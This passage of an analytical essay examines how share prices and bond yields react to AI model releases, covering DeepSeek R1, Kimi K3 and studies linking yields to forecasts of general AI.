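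An investor could reasonably have waited for the app to become popular, since a cheap model affects Nvidia only if people use it. But an app's popularity seems too minor to explain Nvidia losing a sixth of its value. It is more likely that many investors had not thought about what R1's low cost might mean for chip sales until that weekend.

The fall is poor evidence about AI capability. R1 did not advance the frontier, because OpenAI had released a preview of o1 four months earlier. Investors worried that AI companies might buy fewer chips if a leading model needed only a fraction of the usual computing power. According to Taboga, demand for AI chips did not decline over the next 18 months, probably because customers used more AI as it became cheaper.

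Some companies gained from the same news. Zhao (2025), in *Open-source Generative AI and Firm Value*, found that US firms highly exposed to generative AI did 1.2 percent better than firms with little exposure around DeepSeek's release. The gain was larger for firms that had trouble raising money, which fits the idea that a free model lowers the cost of adopting AI. An observer who watched only Nvidia would have taken the release for bad news about AI and missed the gains among AI's customers.

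### A faster reaction to Kimi K3

On 16 July 2026, another Chinese company, Moonshot AI, released a model called Kimi K3, and share prices reacted almost immediately. Taboga compares the two episodes, measuring each change from the closing price on the first date to the closing price on the last:

| | DeepSeek R1, 24–27 January 2025 | Kimi K3, 15–17 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 | −1.5% | −1.5% |
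| Nasdaq 100 | −3.0% | −3.1% |
| World semiconductor shares | −12.0% | −6.7% |
| Nvidia | −17.0% | −4.6% |
| Meta | +1.9% | −5.2% |
| MiniMax | – | −17.1% |
| Zhipu AI | – | −35.1% |

The broad US indexes fell by nearly the same amount both times, but different companies lost the most. Kimi K3 ranked third on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index at release, and it was not unusually cheap. Running the whole index with Kimi K3 cost 29 percent less than with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol but 3.8 times as much as with xAI's Grok 4.5. Investors therefore had little reason to rethink how many chips the industry would need.

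Investors did have a reason to rethink the prospects of other Chinese AI developers. Until then, Zhipu AI had made the highest-scoring open-weight model on the index. Its share price, like a leaderboard rank, can fall when a rival improves. Shares of Alibaba and Tencent, which also develop models but earn most of their money elsewhere, fell less than 2 percent.

Investors may have learned from DeepSeek to read about new Chinese models sooner, but two episodes are not enough to tell. The July 2026 window also included company earnings reports, a wider fall in semiconductor shares and renewed escalation in the US-Iran war. These events could explain most of the fall in the broad indexes, but are unlikely to explain a 35 percent loss at one AI company.

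### Software shares and the average release

In early 2026, software companies' shares fell, and press reports tied the fall to new tools from Anthropic. Investors seem to have feared that customers might use AI to do work for which they had been buying software. Technology shares also fell in January 2025, when investors feared that AI would be too cheap to need many chips. Investors did not think that AI was getting worse in either case.

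A software company's value can fall sharply without a large change in what AI can do. Suppose a company earns the same profit every year, and investors discount future profits at 10 percent a year. If they expect the profits to last 20 years, the company is worth 8.5 times its annual profit. If a new AI tool leads them to expect only 15 years of profits, its value falls 11 percent, to 7.6 times annual profit. The company's expected profit for next year has not changed, and the tool may run on a model that has been on sale for months.

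Journalists also look for a cause after almost every large move in share prices. To find out whether AI releases usually affect share prices, researchers have to include the releases after which prices barely moved.

Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski (2026), in *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure*, studied 29 releases of leading models. They used records from OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to hundreds of AI models and handles about 2 percent of the world's AI usage. They combined weekly growth in tokens, spending and users into a measure of growth in AI use. Then they calculated how closely each company's share price had moved with this measure, and compared the companies whose prices had followed it most and least closely.

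In the five days around a leading developer's release, the strongly linked companies did 1.7 percent better than the weakly linked ones. In weeks without such a release, they did 0.34 percent better, so about 1.4 points seem specific to releases. When Borri and colleagues adjusted for other known influences on share prices, the 1.7 percent advantage fell to 0.9 percent, which was significant only at the 10 percent level. Releases by other developers had a weaker effect.

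This is decent evidence that investors pay attention to new models. But the result depends on a comparison between groups of companies, and it does not show up in the best-known prices. In their study of bonds, Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi also looked at the S&P 500 and Nvidia around 30 releases and found no clear pattern in either. Nvidia can gain from one release and lose from the next, so its average change can be close to zero even if investors react strongly each time.

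### Why expected growth should raise interest rates

Bond prices do not depend on which AI company wins, so they may be a better guide to what investors expect from AI as a whole. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, argue that transformative AI would raise real interest rates, meaning interest rates after inflation. People save less if they expect to be much richer in the future, because they will need the money less. They also save less if they think they will be dead. With fewer people willing to lend, borrowers have to pay more. In its simplest form, the theory is:

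r = ρ + x + g/σ

Here r is the real interest rate, and ρ is the rate of time preference, or how much people prefer spending now to spending a year later. The annual risk of human extinction is x, which Chow and colleagues include in ρ. The growth rate of consumption is g, and σ is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how willing people are to shift spending from one year to another.

With ρ at 1 percent, σ at 1 and no risk of extinction, growth of 2 percent gives a real interest rate of 3 percent. Chow and colleagues count AI as transformative if it raises growth above 30 percent a year, and growth of 30 percent would give a rate of 31 percent. If growth stayed at 2 percent but the extinction risk rose to 5 percent a year, the rate would be 8 percent. High interest rates are therefore consistent with either a very good future or a very bad one.

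Chow, Halperin and Mazlish first made this argument in a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, just after the real interest rate on 30-year US government bonds ended 2022 at 1.6 percent. They concluded that either investors did not expect transformative AI for decades or bonds were badly mispriced.

The 31 percent figure assumes that investors are certain of rapid growth. Suppose instead that they think there is a probability p that extinction or extreme wealth will make a bond's payout worthless to its owner before the bond matures in T years. In the same model, this raises the annual interest rate by −ln(1 − p)/T. On a 30-year bond, a 10 percent probability adds only 0.35 percentage points, and a 50 percent probability adds 2.3. Low interest rates are therefore good evidence that investors do not consider transformative AI nearly certain, but they are not good evidence that investors rule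 it out.

The theory also assumes that an extra dollar becomes less valuable as people get richer. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that economic growth can take different forms. If AI brings new goods that everyone wants, such as treatments for currently incurable diseases, people might still want to save for them however rich they become. Chow and colleagues accept that growth might not raise interest rates in this case, although extinction risk still would.

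### Thirty releases and a fall in yields

*Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) tests whether interest rates respond to new models. The latest version, from July 2026, covers 30 release dates between November 2022, when OpenAI launched ChatGPT, and December 2025. The models came from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI.

A bond's yield is the annual return a buyer earns by holding the bond until it matures, and it falls when the bond's price rises. On average, long-term yields fell around the model releases, by more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. Yields on inflation-protected bonds also fell, so lower expected inflation cannot be the whole explanation.

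Releases came so often that the windows around them overlapped. There were 16 release dates in 2025, and with a window of 30 trading days on either side of each, an average day that year fell within about four windows. Andrews and Farboodi therefore used a regression that estimates a separate effect for each day of the window and assumes that the effects of different releases add up.

They tested the result in several ways, because many other things moved bond yields in these years:

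- In the permutation test, they replaced the release dates with random dates from the same years, 5,000 times, and counted how often the random dates gave an equally extreme result.
- In the time-shift test, they kept the gaps between releases but moved the bond data forwards or backwards by up to 199 trading days. This allows for the possibility that one company's release prompts another's, but they had to leave out releases after 7 July 2025.
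- In the rank correlation test, they checked whether yields fell most around the releases that forecasters took as the best news about AI progress.

For the last test, they measured what each release had revealed by using a Metaculus question about when the first general AI system will appear, meaning one that can pass a demanding Turing test, handle general robotics tasks and do well on tests of knowledge. They classified a release as good news about the pace of progress if the median forecast moved to an earlier date in the 15 trading days before and after it. This gave 17 releases with good news and 13 with bad news.

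Each p-value in the table is the chance of a result at least this extreme if releases had no effect. The p-values are corrected for the number of maturities and bond types that Andrews and Farboodi examined.

| Test and window | All 30 releases | 17 with an earlier date for general AI | 13 with a later date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation, 15 days either side | 0.039 | 0.007 | 0.976 |
| Permutation, 30 days either side | 0.132 | 0.040 | 0.744 |
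| Time shift, 15 days either side | 0.080 | 0.030 | 1.000 |
| Time shift, 30 days either side | 0.150 | 0.120 | 1.000 |

Almost all of the fall in yields comes from the releases with good news. In the shorter window, the rank correlation between changes in the forecast date and changes in the inflation-adjusted ten-year yield was 0.61, so larger shifts to an earlier date tended to come with larger falls in yields. In the longer window, the correlation was only 0.22, which is not significant.

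These results are less solid than they appear from the smallest p-values. In the longer window, which Andrews and Farboodi prefer, the result for all 30 releases is not significant after the correction. They also found that removing certain combinations of two or three releases makes the result for good-news releases insignificant. However, removing any single date made little difference, even 14 March 2023, when GPT-4 and Claude 1 came out. That date could distort the average because Silicon Valley Bank had collapsed four days earlier and many investors were buying government bonds for safety.

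### Yields that fell before the release

Oddly, the fall in yields began 10 to 15 trading days (two to three weeks) before a release. Yields moved normally until then. Andrews and Farboodi point out that some people outside the companies had early access to models. METR, for example, received a version of GPT-4.5 seven days before its release.

Leaks seem an unlikely explanation, because most of the fall would have to come from people who knew about a model before METR did. Leaks would be easier to detect in a prediction market, where insiders can bet directly on a launch. Björkegren (2026), in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, notes that the price of a Polymarket contract on GPT-5's release began to rise four days before the launch. It would be strange if bond traders usually knew a week or more before people betting on the release date. An insider would also have had little reason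 to buy bonds, since the standard theory predicts that faster AI progress lowers their value.

Investors might have picked up public hints about the models' quality, which often appear weeks before a release. Companies may also tend to release models when yields are falling for other reasons. Andrews and Farboodi checked for this by drawing their random dates from central bank meetings, economic data releases, bond auctions and technology conferences, and the fall in long-maturity yields around good-news releases still stood out. This makes a coincidence less likely, but the comparison leaves out any event that wasn't listed.

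### Why yields might fall on good news

Yields fell most around releases that made forecasters expect general AI sooner, the opposite of what Chow and colleagues' theory predicts. If we take the theory literally, investors responded to these releases by expecting less growth, a lower risk of extinction or a lower chance of extreme wealth.

The necessary changes in belief are implausibly large. Andrews and Farboodi calculate that an average release would have lowered either expected growth by 0.049 percentage points a year (with σ at 0.5) or the annual chance of extinction or extreme wealth by 0.098 points. Over 30 releases, the second figure adds up to 2.93 points, so the annual chance must have been at least 2.93 percent in November 2022, which is a 59 percent chance within 30 years. Investors would have had to think extinction or extreme wealth within 30 years more likely than not before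 ChatGPT came out, then give up the idea as AI improved. Within the model, this conclusion follows unless the chance kept rising again between releases.

A more natural explanation is that new models make the future less certain, but this does not seem to explain much of the fall in yields. People save more when they are unsure how they will fare, which lowers interest rates. In the simple model with σ equal to 1, this effect subtracts half the variance of growth from the interest rate, so yields would fall by ten basis points if the standard deviation of growth rose from 2 to 5 percentage points. But uncertainty about long-run growth compounds over time, so it should lower rates for distant years more than rates for nearer ones. Andrews and Farboodi found instead that rates for all years from 10 to 20 years ahead fell by about the same amount.

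Several explanations depend on who benefits from AI. The formula applies to the people who buy bonds, whose income may not grow at the same rate as the economy. If AI raises total growth from 2 to 3 percent, but bond buyers expect their own spending to grow by 1.9 percent instead of 2 because AI threatens their jobs, yields fall by ten basis points even though the economy is growing faster. In Ricardo Caballero's model, yields also fall, but because AI makes shareholders richer. Wealthy people save a large part of what they gain and put some of those savings into bonds.

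Another theory, from Kung, Lustig and Paron, is that faster growth would bring the US government more tax revenue and make its bonds safer. If so, insurance against a US default should have become cheaper around good-news releases. Andrews and Farboodi found no strong pattern in the price of this insurance, which counts against the theory.

Higher expectations for AI can also raise yields. Companies may borrow more to build data centers, which pushes interest rates up. Maresca (2025), in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations*, modeled households that save to control more of the AI labor that will replace workers, and found that interest rates would rise substantially before transformative AI arrived. A year later, Maresca published a model in which AI progress lowers the interest rate on safe bonds. Because reasonable assumptions can lead to either result, a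 forecaster cannot infer from a fall in yields that investors expect less from AI.

Readers have drawn opposite conclusions from the bond results. Marginal Revolution's *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025) answered its title question with a plain "No". In *What Model Releases Do and Don’t Tell Us*, MIT FutureTech also read the falls as a sign that investors did not expect transformative AI soon. Andrews and Farboodi now conclude that investors may take the possibility seriously, because bonds unrelated to AI moved when new models came out.

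None of these theories explains why yields did not rise around the 13 releases with bad news. Andrews and Farboodi suggest that those releases were not really disappointing. On another Metaculus question, the probability of human-level AI before 2040 rose by an average of 0.5 points around the bad-news releases, compared with 1.3 points around the good-news ones. But that probability had been above 95 percent since autumn 2023, so almost all of the evidence comes from the first few releases. With only 13 events, yields may also have risen slightly without the study detecting it.

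### Open-weight models

Nearly all the models in the first version of the bond study were closed, meaning their developers kept the weights secret. Björkegren added open-weight releases from Meta, Alibaba, Mistral and others, bringing the total to 47 releases between late 2022 and August 2025. Yields on 30-year bonds fell by 13 to 18 basis points around the 24 closed releases and rose by 11 to 15 around the 23 open ones.

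This greatly reduces the total effect of AI releases on interest rates. Using the middle of each range, the closed releases would together have lowered the 30-year yield by 3.7 percentage points, and the open ones would have raised it by 3.0. The net decline of 0.7 points averages about 1.6 basis points per release, which is indistinguishable from zero. A net effect this small no longer implies that investors made implausibly large changes to their beliefs about growth or extinction.

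If investors were responding only to how capable AI had become, open and closed models should have moved yields in the same direction. Björkegren suggests that an open model may lead many more companies to borrow and invest in AI, while the gains from a closed model go mainly to its developer. The difference might also be a coincidence of release dates. For example, OpenAI released its open-weight gpt-oss models two days before GPT-5, so the regression estimates a rise for one release and a fall for the other from nearly the same trading days.

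Björkegren found no meaningful difference between releases that moved Metaculus's date earlier and those that moved it later, which seems to contradict the main result of Andrews and Farboodi. Differences between the samples explain part of the disagreement, because mixing open and closed releases can hide opposite effects. Among closed releases alone, Björkegren also estimated larger falls when the date moved earlier, but with a very large margin of error. When Andrews and Farboodi added 14 releases by Meta and DeepSeek to their sample, yields still fell around good-news releases, but the result was less statistically significant.

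### Reading a single release

An average over 30 releases does little to help a forecaster judge this week's model from prices. The ten-year yield typically moved by roughly 6 basis points a day in these years. At that rate, random movement alone would have a standard deviation of about 33 basis points over 30 trading days (6 × √30), more than three times the average effect of a release.

If half of all releases bring news that lowers yields by 10 basis points and the other half bring none, a 20-basis-point fall in yields around a release should raise a forecaster's probability that it brought such news only from 50 to 53 percent.

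The early decline in yields cannot serve as a warning of a release either. Yields began to fall two weeks before the release date, but an analyst watching them fall at the time would not know whether a release was coming. With daily moves of 6 basis points, yields would fall by at least 10 basis points in about a third of all 15-day periods, whether or not a release was near. Andrews and Farboodi's method also cannot classify a release as good or bad news until three weeks after it. Like same-day order flow in currency markets, their regression is better at explaining price changes than at forecasting them.

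An earlier version of the study, *Pricing Transformative AI* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025), gives another reason for doubt. It reports that yields fell by an average of more than 12 basis points around releases in 2023 and 2024, but that the size of the moves, ignoring direction, was no larger than on other dates. If releases had given bond investors important news, yields should have moved more than usual, as the two economists had expected.

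Single events are much easier to identify in share prices. Nvidia's shares typically moved by about 3 percent a day in this period, so their 17 percent fall in January 2025 was clearly unusual. It is harder to work out what news caused a fall. Nvidia's fall came from a belief about costs, Zhipu AI's from the arrival of a competitor, and the fall in software shares from AI's possible effects on other businesses. In each case, analysts interpreted the fall after they had seen which shares fell.

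### Testing the pattern on later releases

The releases of 2026 offer a good test of the bond result, because Andrews and Farboodi's sample ends in December 2025. The 2025 releases provided a partial test, and yields again fell around those with good news. But Andrews and Farboodi changed their method between versions of the paper. They dropped DeepSeek from the main sample, replaced simple averages with a regression, doubled their preferred window from 15 to 30 days and introduced the Metaculus split. They also changed some release dates, moving OpenAI's o1 from 5 December 2024 to 12 September 2024, when the preview was released.

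Each of these changes is easy to defend, but together they leave room for choices that happen to favor the result. A proper test would apply the July 2026 method unchanged, including the four companies and the rule for choosing dates, to every release since then. The result would hold up if yields again fell more around good-news releases than around random dates. If open-weight releases also raised yields again, Björkegren's result would be much more convincing.

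Even a successful test would show only that releases affect bonds. To help forecast AI progress, a price change would have to predict something still unknown, such as how far the best ECI score will be above or below its trend three months later. Developers publish benchmark scores on the day they release a model, so a price change over the following week is useful only if it improves on a forecast made from those scores. The forecaster would also have to decide in advance which price to watch and whether a rise or a fall means faster progress.

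If changes in bond yields had a correlation of 0.2 with later surprises in the ECI, a forecaster would need about 190 releases to have a good chance of detecting it, which would take about 12 years at the 2025 rate of 16 release dates a year. Fewer releases may be enough for share prices, which react more strongly to each one, but only if investors' fears about costs and competitors do not obscure what they have learned about capability.
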